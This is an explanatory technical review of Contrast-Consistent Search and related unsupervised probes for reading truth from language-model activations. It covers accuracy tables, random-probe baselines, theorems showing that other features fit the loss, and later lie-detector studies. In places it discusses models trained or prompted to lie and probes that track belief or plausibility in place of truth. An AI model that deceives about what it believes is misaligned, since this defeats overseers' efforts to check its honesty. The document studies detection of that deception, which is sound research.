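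The PCA probe averaged 69.2% in the 2022 tests, 2 points below CCS. Emmons suggested that CCS's bias term might explain the gap. But the bias cancels out of the final decision, so it could only help by changing which weights the training finds. Fry and colleagues found the reverse order on five datasets, with 73.1% for PCA and 71.1% for CCS.

CCS and PCA can still differ widely in accuracy. Schouten and Bloem compared them at two positions in the text, the answer itself and the full stop after it. On Amazon reviews, both reached 94% at the answer, but at the full stop CCS scored 93% and PCA 53%. On simple statements about cities, CCS scored 98% at the full stop and PCA 51%. The direction of greatest variation at the full stop evidently wasn't the difference between right and wrong answers. PCA is a good shortcut when that difference is the largest one in the activations. Schouten and Bloem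 note that this is especially likely at the answer token, which is where Burns and colleagues took their activations.

### Accuracy in the 2022 tests

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all published between 2019 and 2021 and far weaker than current ones. Only GPT-J, like most later chatbots, generates text one token at a time with a single network.

To set a strong baseline, "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" corrected the models' own zero-shot answers for bias towards one answer. A model might prefer "positive" for almost every review because it is a more common word. Calibration shifts the threshold until the model gives each answer half the time, which suits datasets with balanced labels. This raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

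The table shows each method's percent accuracy, averaged over all ten datasets and all prompts. The average in the last column excludes T0, which had trained on several of the datasets.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
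| PCA probe | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The 4-point advantage over zero-shot answers is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled, since Burns and colleagues put the standard error at no more than 0.8 points. But the advantage varies widely between models. CCS did 12.7 points better than zero-shot on T5 and about 2 points worse on RoBERTa. The average advantage across the four models other than T5 is less than 2 points.

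T5 also gives the strongest support for the idea of latent knowledge. Its own answers were not much better than guessing, but logistic regression on its activations reached 84.6% accuracy, so the activations contained a lot of relevant information that didn't show up in the answers. CCS recovered a good part of that information without labels.

CCS did much worse on GPT-J, scoring 61.7% compared with 82.1% on UnifiedQA. Logistic regression scored 16 points higher than CCS on GPT-J, so the information was in the activations and CCS mostly failed to find it. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns wrote that CCS still occasionally got random accuracy and seemed less consistent on models like GPT-J, for reasons the team didn't understand.

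The accuracy of CCS varied less with prompt wording than that of calibrated zero-shot answers, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. This is a practical advantage, although a probe for any stable feature of the text might also have it.

The accuracy of CCS also depends on the task, which averages over ten datasets hide. In the more recent tests by Schouten and Bloem, CCS did far worse on COPA (59%) and RTE (54%) than on the two sets of reviews, averaged over 30 random starting points. The starting point made almost no difference on the reviews, but accuracy on COPA and RTE varied by about 6 points between starts. Schouten and Bloem conclude that CCS becomes unreliable on datasets whose contrast pairs don't isolate a single feature. The pairs made from sentiment reviews evidently do isolate one, though it isn't clear which.

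### Did the probe learn more than a quirk of one dataset?

High accuracy on one dataset could come from a quirk of that dataset, so Burns and colleagues also tested each probe on the other nine.

The probes transferred well. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% average for probes tested on the same datasets they were trained on. Training on IMDB, a sentiment dataset, gave similar results to training on DBpedia, a topic dataset. Burns and colleagues suggest that Amazon works so well because the difference between right and wrong answers is especially pronounced on easy tasks. They conclude that models may have a task-independent representation of truth, which CCS may approximately find.

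This is good evidence that the probe isn't just reacting to particular answer words, since a probe that only reacted to "positive" and "negative" would not work on questions with the answers "choice 1" and "choice 2". The later rerun in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* supports the same conclusion, because a single probe trained on several datasets at once did about as well as a separate probe for each.

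Two details weaken the transfer result. Burns and colleagues centred the activations separately for each dataset, so the probe was adjusted to the new data, though without labels. They also say they chose the sign for each test set. If they did this in the transfer tests too, a probe could have scored well on both film reviews and BoolQ even if a high output meant "true" for one and "false" for the other. A feature shared between datasets also need not be truth. For example, a probe for how well the answer fits the text would transfer between most of them as well.

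Another worry was that the probe only reads off the answer the model is about to give. To test this, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and moved the answer from the end of the prompt to the middle. The new prompt began with a statement that the following review "expresses a [label] sentiment", with "positive" or "negative" as the label, and ended with the review itself. The last token was therefore part of the review and the same in both copies. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, while a method based on the model's output at that token reached 71.6%. So CCS can find information that the output largely lacks, at least for sentiment. That information could still be whether the label matched the tone of the review.

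### The misleading prefix

The experiment closest to the original motivation tried to make models give false answers. Language models continue text in the style it began in, so a model that has just read several wrong answers might give another, even if it internally represents the right one. Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that the square root of a banana is 42.

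Most of the models were hardly affected, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose by 3 points. UnifiedQA was the exception, with its zero-shot accuracy falling from 80.4% to 70.9% while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues present this as initial evidence that CCS can work when a model's output is unreliable.

The result also depended on where in the model they looked. The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder. When they trained CCS on the decoder, which is closer to the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for the zero-shot answers. They took this to mean that earlier layers are less tied to the model's output. That fits the hope behind truth probes, but it also means that CCS was robust when trained on the encoder's activations, not in general.

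Burns and colleagues raise a more serious problem themselves, in a footnote and an appendix. When they replaced the absurd answers with correct ones, the results were qualitatively similar. If a prefix of correct answers also lowers accuracy, the absurd ones can't have lowered it just by being false. They suggest that the prefix may instead have lowered accuracy by making the prompt unlike the model's usual input.

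Burns and colleagues also looked at the words UnifiedQA rated most likely as answers to the IMDB questions. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first, and several of their synonyms also ranked high. With it, most of the likely words were unrelated to sentiment, and many were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. The researchers see this as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix and producing false text as a result. It looks more like the model was failing to answer the question than concealing the right answer, since a model imitating a liar should prefer "negative" for a glowing review, not an unrelated number.

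## How much of the accuracy comes from the data and the scoring?

Much of the accuracy comes from the data and the scoring. Fry and colleagues tested probes with random, untrained weights on five of the original datasets. These probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS, so they achieved about two-thirds of CCS's gain over 50% without any training. The rest could come from the CCS loss, but simpler methods get similar results from the same contrast pairs.

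### Contrast pairs without the CCS loss

Emmons argued in 2023 that contrast pairs explain CCS's performance better than its search for logical consistency does, although he had often heard people credit the search and almost never the pairs. He used numbers that Burns and colleagues had already published. The PCA probe, which has no consistency loss, scored 69.2%, or 97% of CCS's 71.2%. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences within pairs fall into two clusters, scored 69.8%, or 98%. (Another version of the paper by Burns and colleagues gives 70.1% and 70.2%.)

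Ratios like these slightly overstate how close the other methods come to CCS, since random guessing would already get 70% of CCS's accuracy. If we count only accuracy above 50%, the PCA probe still gets 91% of CCS's gain over chance and the clustering method gets 93%.

PCA implicitly rewards both confidence and consistency, as the decomposition of its objective showed, so Emmons doesn't conclude that consistency is irrelevant. If a probe scores each statement between −1 and 1, a pair with scores of 1 and −1 is confident and consistent, and has a squared gap of 4. The squared gap is 0 for scores of 1 and 1, which are confident but contradictory, and only 0.04 for scores of 0.1 and −0.1, which are consistent but not confident.

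Emmons also pointed to a precedent from 2016, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and ran PCA on the differences. The main direction sorted other words by gender. Emmons had some doubts about this result because ten pairs is very few and the published plot showed only selected words. But if the result holds up, the method finds whatever the two halves of the pairs differ in, which need not be truth.

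Fry and colleagues found support for Emmons when they tried several other objectives on the same contrast pairs. The best averaged 75.6%, more than 4 points above CCS. They used labels to tune that objective, so the comparison with an unsupervised method isn't fair, but it does suggest that the accuracy doesn't depend on the particular loss CCS uses. Contrast pairs aren't always enough, though. On AG News, with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, a supervised probe reached 95%, while every unsupervised method scored between 51% and 54%.

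Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two methods give the same answers, so Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS and PCA directly. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on this share of the questions:

$$ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)$$

If two methods are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, of examples. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts for every model and dataset in the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons and as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little. Two methods that both tracked truth would also tend to fail on the same confusing reviews, which weakens this evidence. Still, the agreement and the accuracies together make it hard to argue that CCS finds something PCA can't.

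### What choosing the sign can add

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose each probe's sign. This choice gives the probe one bit of information from the labels and keeps its accuracy from falling below 50%.

We can calculate how much that bit helps a probe that knows nothing. Suppose it guesses independently on 400 test questions. It will get 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The typical distance from 200, in either direction, is about 8 questions. Since the scoring turns a bad result into a good one, the average score is about 208 out of 400, or 52%. For n questions, the general formula is approximately:

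$$\text{expected accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

Choosing the better sign for independent guesses gives an accuracy of about 53% on COPA, which has only 200 test questions. So a reported accuracy of 52% or 53% may mean nothing. But 75% would require 300 correct answers out of 400, which is ten standard deviations above the average for guessing, and choosing the sign can't bring independent guesses close to that.

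Later researchers kept this way of scoring. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues compared their own method with CCS, and for CCS they reported the result from the better sign and the best layer. CCS scored 67% on maths problems (against 77% for their method), 63% on TruthfulQA (against 91%) and 53% on judging which answers are more helpful (against 68%). Picking the best layer raises the score that guessing could reach by chance, so the 53% is probably not evidence that CCS does better than guessing.

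### Why an untrained probe can reach 75%

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a March 2023 post by Fabien Roger, contains the first published test of random probes. Roger used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and for each model kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate, to ensure that the activations contained the information CCS was supposed to find. Roger ran every experiment from ten random starting points, using a version of the original code with its major bugs fixed.

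Random probes averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. CCS did better than that, but comparing it with 50% had overstated its achievement. Roger recommended random probes as the baseline for future work, and Burns agreed in the comments. Farquhar and colleagues later adopted this baseline.

Random weights can do this well because a random probe applies one direction to all the questions instead of guessing separately on each. If right and wrong answers differ in the same way throughout the dataset, almost any direction will pick up a little of that difference and push either every question towards the correct side or every question towards the wrong side. Both cases count as successes because of the sign choice. Without it, they would cancel out and random probes would average 50%.

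A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the difference within each pair has one part that depends only on which answer is correct, plus noise spread evenly over many directions. If V<sub>answer</sub> and V<sub>rest</sub> are the amounts of variation due to each part, the average accuracy of a random probe after choosing the sign is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{V_{\text{rest}}}}$$

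If the answer accounts for as much variance as everything else combined, the arctangent is π/4 and the accuracy is exactly 75%. If it accounts for only a tenth as much, accuracy is still about 60%. Real activations are messier, but the model explains why random probes do well when something related to the correct answer is very prominent in the activations. We can't use the model to determine whether that something is truth.

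Burns had two objections to Roger's reading. First, he considered the difference between 75% and 95% accuracy large, because it means 5 errors per hundred questions instead of 25. Second, he doubted that random probes would do this well on most models and datasets. He expected UnifiedQA to have an especially prominent truth-like direction because its developers had trained it to answer questions, and IMDB was among the easiest datasets.

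We can check both objections against later results from Fry and colleagues. The table shows their accuracies, in percent, averaged over four sets of activations: UnifiedQA's encoder, UnifiedQA's decoder, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo.

| Dataset | Random probe | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 71.7 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 90.7 |
| Amazon | 70.7 | 85.7 | 80.7 | 93.0 |
| BoolQ | 62.0 | 66.7 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
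| RTE | 57.5 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| AG News | 57.3 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 94.9 |

Burns was right that 75% isn't typical of random probes. They do much better on the two sentiment datasets than on the others, and on GPT-Neo they averaged only 56%. The fivefold reduction isn't typical either. Across the whole table, CCS makes about a fifth fewer errors than random probes, and on IMDB about half as many. On AG News, CCS does worse than random probes. With DeBERTa's activations, it scored 50% while random probes averaged 65%, so training the probe lost information that a random direction would have kept.

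### Twenty probes or one feature?

If random directions often work, there may be many good probes, and CCS may have no particular reason to find the right one. Roger tested this with a procedure Nora Belrose suggested. Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to twenty. When Roger trained the probes on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

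This matters because Burns had hoped that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would be enough to identify the model's own beliefs among them. Roger argued that combinations of the twenty directions often work too, so singling out the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information.

Burns replied that twenty directions need not represent twenty different features. If true and false answers form two well-separated clusters, many boundaries can separate them, and the resulting probes will all sort the answers in roughly the same way. He cared about whether the probes gave different answers.

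Roger gave a simple example of this in the same discussion, in which every true statement has activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that reads only the first number is always right, and so is a probe that reads only the second. These probes are perpendicular, but they detect the same thing.

The data from Fry and colleagues contain a real case like this. They measured the similarity between probe directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With DeBERTa's activations on IMDB, the PCA and CCS directions had an average similarity of only 0.06. Yet the PCA probe was 95.0% accurate and the CCS probe 95.5%, so they must have given the same answer on at least 90% of the reviews. So Burns's explanation is plausible, and counting perpendicular directions is a poor way to count features.

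In another experiment, Roger subtracted the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones and removed the resulting direction from the data. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is effectively just one truth-like direction, but the result doesn't establish that. Another commenter built artificial data with two independent features that each predicted the label, and removing the difference in averages made linear probes fail there too. Once the two groups have the same average in every direction, a linear probe usually has little left to separate them by, however many features there were to begin with, though Roger noted that there are exceptions.

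The disagreement is also hard to settle with these datasets. Two probes could give the same answer on every film review and still give different answers about whether the diamond is in the vault. Either probe would do if we only wanted high accuracy on reviews, but to elicit latent knowledge we need the one that still works when people can't check the answer.

### One probe for all the datasets

The result in Roger's post that most favors CCS is that a single shared probe did about as well as separate probes for each dataset. Burns and colleagues had found the same thing, with an average accuracy of 71.5% when they trained on all ten datasets together and 71.2% when they trained on each one separately.

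Roger concluded that CCS finds some property the datasets share, but that nobody knew whether this property corresponded to the model's beliefs. Burns agreed, and doubted that models at the time had beliefs in any deep sense.

### Poor consistency and distracting endings

Roger also found that, on test questions, the trained probes sometimes lacked the logical consistency that was supposed to identify truth. They often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as false, and their loss could exceed the 0.20 of the best constant guess. Much of the time they still scored the right answer higher than the wrong one, which was enough to select it. According to Roger, the original paper had hidden this problem by plotting the probe's outputs on its training questions without saying so. Burns acknowledged the omission and said the team would correct it.

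But he didn't think the high test loss mattered much. CCS doesn't need labels, so researchers can always include the questions they care about in the training data, and he saw the method mainly as a way of finding accurate clusters. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a classifier, but it gives up some of the original argument. If a probe's answers to new questions are logically inconsistent, consistency can't be the reason to trust them.

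The last experiment added text after the answer. A probe that detects whether a statement is true should still work if a few irrelevant words follow the statement. CCS still worked on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" sometimes made CCS much less accurate. Supervised probes were unaffected, so the activations still contained the information. CCS was less affected by the extra text when Roger used activations from eight layers earlier.

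Roger tentatively suggested that GPT-J's last layer mostly contains what the model needs to predict the next word. Right after an answer, that may well include whether the answer was correct. After "Mark for this question:", the model has to predict something else, and the answer's correctness may no longer stand out. If so, some of the accuracy in the original tests came from reading the activations right after the answer, which Burns and colleagues almost always put at the very end.

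### Replacing the loss

More recently, Schouten and Bloem looked for a method that keeps the useful parts of the CCS loss without its random starting points. They found that the confidence loss draws probes towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, but this variation may have nothing to do with truth. They argue that researchers should instead judge consistency relative to how much the activations vary.

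They propose two ways to do this. As before, s⁺ and s⁻ are the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. The first new method drops PCA's reward for scores far from zero and simply minimises the average product:

$$\text{mean}\left[s^+ s^-\right]$$

This is most negative when the scores have opposite signs, though large scores still count for more. The second method removes that preference by minimising a ratio:

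$$\frac{\text{mean}\left[(s^+ + s^-)^2\right]}{\text{mean}\left[(s^+)^2\right] + \text{mean}\left[(s^-)^2\right]}$$

The ratio is 0 if the two scores always cancel out and 2 if they are always identical. Both problems have exact solutions that standard linear algebra can find, so there are no training runs that could reach different solutions. Someone still has to choose the sign, because reversing a direction changes neither quantity.

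On Llama-2-7b, both methods matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS gave stable results. They also scored 93% at the full stop after an Amazon review, where PCA failed. The information PCA missed there wasn't hard to find, since the direction with the second-largest variation was 92% accurate. On COPA and RTE, where CCS depended heavily on its starting point, the new methods gave a single answer, but it was right only about half the time.

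The new methods rank directions and give each a value for how strongly it separates the two halves of the pairs. For Amazon reviews, the first direction's value was far above the rest. For COPA, two directions stood out, and for some other datasets the values were spread over many. CCS was unreliable on exactly the datasets where no single direction dominated, so Schouten and Bloem attribute its instability to the datasets rather than to bad luck in training.

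They read the COPA examples that scored highest on the strongest direction and found that it tracked sentiment, although the dataset was meant to test common sense. One question asks for the more likely cause of a woman filing a restraining order against a man, and offers "The man called her" and "The man stalked her". Another asks what happened after a host served dinner, and the options are that the guests were gracious or that they were hungry. In both, the direction picked out the more unpleasant answer, which is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. The second strongest direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, but they needed the labels to identify it as the one to use.

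## Which features other than truth fit the training objective equally well?

The CCS loss compares the two probabilities in a pair with each other and never with the right answer, so it can't penalise a probe for tracking unpleasantness instead of correctness, as the strongest direction on COPA did. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss whose answers depend only on that property. Linear probes are more restricted, but they can still satisfy the loss with features other than truth.

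### A perfect probe for an arbitrary property

Pick any property that each question either has or lacks, and write h(q) = 1 if question q has it and h(q) = 0 if it doesn't. The property can be completely irrelevant to the answer. Now define a probe by:

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two probabilities always add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too:

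$$L = \left(h + (1 - h) - 1\right)^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

The probe's averaged prediction for the question is:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h + 1 - (1 - h)\right) = h$$

So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is the value of the property. This proves the first theorem.

This example uses four invented film reviews. The property is whether a review mentions a dog, and x⁺ is the copy of the review that ends in "positive".

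| Review | Dog? | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm film about a boy and his dog." | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive | positive |
| "The dog was the only decent actor in this mess." | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive | negative |
| "I laughed from start to finish." | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative | positive |
| "Two hours I will never get back." | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative | negative |

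The probe has zero loss and 50% accuracy. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide four reviews into "yes" and "no", and each has its own zero-loss probe. Only one of these probes gets every review right, and one other gets every review wrong, which the sign choice would turn into a perfect score. For 600 training questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ such probes, and the loss can't be used to choose among them because it is zero for all of them.

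A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches those values. The second theorem therefore covers probes with any outputs. Take a probe p whose answer to question q is f(q), and any yes-or-no property g. Then there is another probe p′ that has the same loss as p but whose answers are g:

$$p'(x) = \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{if } f(q) = g(q) \\ 1 - p(x) & \text{if } f(q) \neq g(q) \end{cases}$$

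In words, keep the original probabilities wherever the probe already gives the answer you want, and flip both of them wherever it doesn't.

This doesn't quite work with the original loss, because its confidence part rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05. Flipping it gives 0.1 and 0.8, with a loss of only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this bias towards low probabilities, so they use a symmetric version in the theorem and in their experiments:

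$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\left(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-\right)^2$$

With this correction, both pairs have a loss of 0.02.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that their theorems prove only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them even if it can. Which probe training finds depends on factors such as the prompt, the optimisation method and the model, and therefore on which features are prominent in the activations. The most prominent feature could be knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that it will be. The theorems therefore show that a low loss is not by itself evidence that CCS has succeeded, but they don't show that CCS fails.

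### What a linear probe has to find

A linear probe can't represent most of the solutions the first theorem allows. To see why, in the sentiment datasets, let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one, and let a be +1 if the last word is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The product sa is then +1 when the last word fits the review and −1 when it doesn't.

| Review | Last word | s | a | sa |
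|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | positive | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Favourable | negative | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hostile | positive | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Hostile | negative | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the activations contain a separate direction for each of these three quantities. A linear probe can weight them however it likes, so before the sigmoid its total is:

$$z = \alpha s + \beta a + \gamma\, sa + b$$

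Centring removes the βa term, because a has the same value for every text in a group. If the dataset has equal numbers of favourable and hostile reviews, centring leaves the other terms alone. The totals for the two halves of a pair are then:

$$z^+ = (\alpha + \gamma)s + b, \qquad z^- = (\alpha - \gamma)s + b$$

If γ = 0, the two totals are equal, and so are the two probabilities. We know from the constant-guess calculation that a pair with equal probabilities has a loss of at least 0.20, and this also holds for the symmetric loss. So a probe that reads only the review's sentiment, however accurately, can't beat a probe that ignores the text.

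If α and b are zero, the totals become γs and −γs, which give probabilities that add up to exactly one. With γ = 5, these probabilities are about 0.993 and 0.007, and the loss is about 0.00005. The loss approaches zero as γ grows.

A linear probe needs a feature that changes when the appended answer changes. On film reviews, the obvious one is whether the last word matches the review's tone. The truth label was defined as whether the answer matches the dataset's label, so truth and this agreement always have the same value on these pairs. A probe for agreement therefore has the same loss and accuracy as a probe for truth. Collecting more reviews or centring more strongly wouldn't help, because any step that removed the agreement feature would also remove the truth signal.

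### Do models represent arbitrary combinations?

The dog probe has to score "positive" above "negative" when the review mentions a dog, and the other way round when it doesn't. No weighting of separate directions for "mentions a dog" and "ends in positive" can do this, for the same reason that sentiment alone can't. The activations would need a direction for whether the two features agree. This is the same as a direction for their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is true, but with the sign reversed.

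Sam Marks assumed that models have no direction for something as useless as dog-XOR-positive, and ran the experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post, to prove it. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, some containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then used labels to train linear probes on activations from Llama-2-13B.

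The probes classified almost perfectly whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" was true of a statement. They still did so after Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does. They failed when he scrambled the model's weights, so their success isn't just a result of having thousands of activation values to fit.

Marks thought this might explain why CCS succeeds on small models, which had always puzzled him. A direction for whether "great" appears in the review XOR "positive" appears at the end would help identify the correct answer. A model could have such a direction without understanding much of the review.

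One reason to doubt that the result makes every property a serious rival to truth is a replication attempt in the comments, which used Amazon reviews and a different model. Probes for the two separate features were over 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%. If the four combinations of the features are equally common, a probe can score 75% without representing the XOR, because "at least one is true" agrees with "exactly one is true" in three cases out of four. The commenter described the replication result as low-confidence, but it is on one of the original ten datasets.

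The second reason is that Marks's XOR direction accounted for little of the variation in the activations. "Contains 'not'" lay along the first principal component and "starts with Alice" along the third, while their XOR only became visible after the fifth. A supervised probe can use its labels to find a direction with little variation, but CCS and PCA have no labels and tend to find directions with a lot of variation.

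In ordinary film reviews, features related to dogs are probably not a concern. Agreement with the review's tone is a much more serious alternative to truth, because computing it helps a model predict the next word.

### Low loss and chance accuracy

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on simpler material than film reviews. They paired statements with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The statements covered scientific facts and facts about companies, and the activations came from three late layers of Meta's LLaMA 30b.

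| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

All three losses are far below 0.20, and all three accuracies are close to 50%, the lowest score the sign choice allows. In the first two rows, the probes had mostly learned whether a sentence contained a negation. In the first theorem's terms, this is the property that every question has. In the third row, the probe reached a low loss in some other way that was equally useless for finding truth.

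Centring was supposed to prevent the first kind of failure. It makes a linear probe's average total the same for both groups of training texts, so the probe can't put every plain statement on one side and every negated one on the other. But these results come from a small neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use whatever other differences remain between the groups.

Levinstein and Herrmann say they tried a variety of methods and settings, with accuracies between 50% and 57%, so the choice of hidden layer alone is less likely to explain the poor results. But CCS did well in Schouten and Bloem's later tests on statements about cities, so it can work on plain factual sentences, at least with some models and datasets.

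Supervised probes had trouble with negation too. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains a small neural network on labelled statements about several topics and tests it on a topic left out of training. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, after training on plain statements about other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
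| Negated, after adding plain statements on the same topic and negated ones on the other | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would give a negated sentence the same score as the original, so if it classified 82% of the plain scientific statements correctly, it would classify about 18% of the negated ones correctly. The actual accuracy on negated statements was around 40%, which suggests that "not" changed some of the probe's answers, but far too few. The probe may have learned something closer to whether the words belong together than whether the sentence is true.

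### Why consistency can't single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that these failures have a deeper cause. For any statement x and any property P that statements can have, the laws of probability guarantee that:

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". If P in the equation is "commonly believed", the chance that x is true and commonly believed and the chance that x is false or not commonly believed add up to one. So "true and commonly believed" satisfies the laws of probability just as well as "true" does. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that checking all the laws of probability would exclude some properties, but think it would not come close to isolating truth.

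I would not rest the case on this equation alone, one might say, and there is a concrete reason.

CCS applies the same probe to a statement and its negation, so the second probability should be the chance that the negation is true and commonly believed. That chance differs from the second term in the equation when the statement is a common misconception, such as the idea that the colour red enrages bulls.

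| What the probe detects | "Red enrages bulls" | "Red doesn't enrage bulls" | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The loss does penalise the two mixtures if the training data include misconceptions. If every true answer is also the one people believe, all four features have zero loss. But "commonly believed" has zero loss in both cases, and Levinstein and Herrmann list it as a rival to truth, so their conclusion still holds. It is also the feature ELK researchers should worry about most, since the human simulator would report it.

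Stricter consistency conditions may not rule out features other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent other people's beliefs, because keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people think makes internet text easier to predict. Those beliefs will tend to be consistent in the same ways as the model's own knowledge. They make this argument in response to Burns's hope that a model has only a few truth-like features.

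Newer methods haven't removed the difficulty. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no technique that reliably did well on the three challenges it set.

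### What transfer can and can't exclude

The best reply to these objections is the transfer between tasks that Burns and colleagues reported. A feature tied to one dataset can't easily explain this transfer, since whether a review mentions a dog doesn't help determine which class an encyclopedia article belongs to.

Transfer is therefore strong evidence against the arbitrary properties in the theorems. It is much weaker evidence against a feature that favours the right answer in every dataset for the same reason. One candidate is how likely the answer is as a continuation of the text. "Positive" is likely after a glowing review, and "choice 2" is likely when the second choice names the article's topic.

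Likelihood also fits the CCS loss. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers. Their shares of the total always add up to one:

$$\frac{r^+}{r^+ + r^-} + \frac{r^-}{r^+ + r^-} = 1$$

A probe that output these shares would have zero consistency loss, and its confidence loss would be small whenever the model strongly preferred one answer.

The simplest version of this explanation is that the probe copies the model's output probabilities. The 2022 results for T5 and DeBERTa count against that, because CCS found information in those models that their outputs largely lacked. But a model could represent how well an answer fits the preceding text without fully reflecting it in its output. A probe for what most people would answer should also transfer between tasks.

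Features such as plausibility differ from truth when the right answer is surprising. For example, Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun. A plausibility probe would probably classify that statement as false, while a truth probe would classify it as true if the model had learned the fact.

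## What do the probes find when the text contains a more prominent feature?

If the text contains a feature that stands out more than the right answer, unsupervised probes often detect that feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding words to the prompts of three of the original datasets. On film reviews, a single added word reduced accuracy to 50%, and many probes sorted the reviews by that word.

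### How the experiments worked

Farquhar and colleagues used the IMDB, BoolQ and DBpedia datasets, and left out the others for legal reasons or because the 2022 probes had done poorly on them. They tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it further trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a much larger model that generates text one token at a time. They took activations from the encoder's output in the two T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla.

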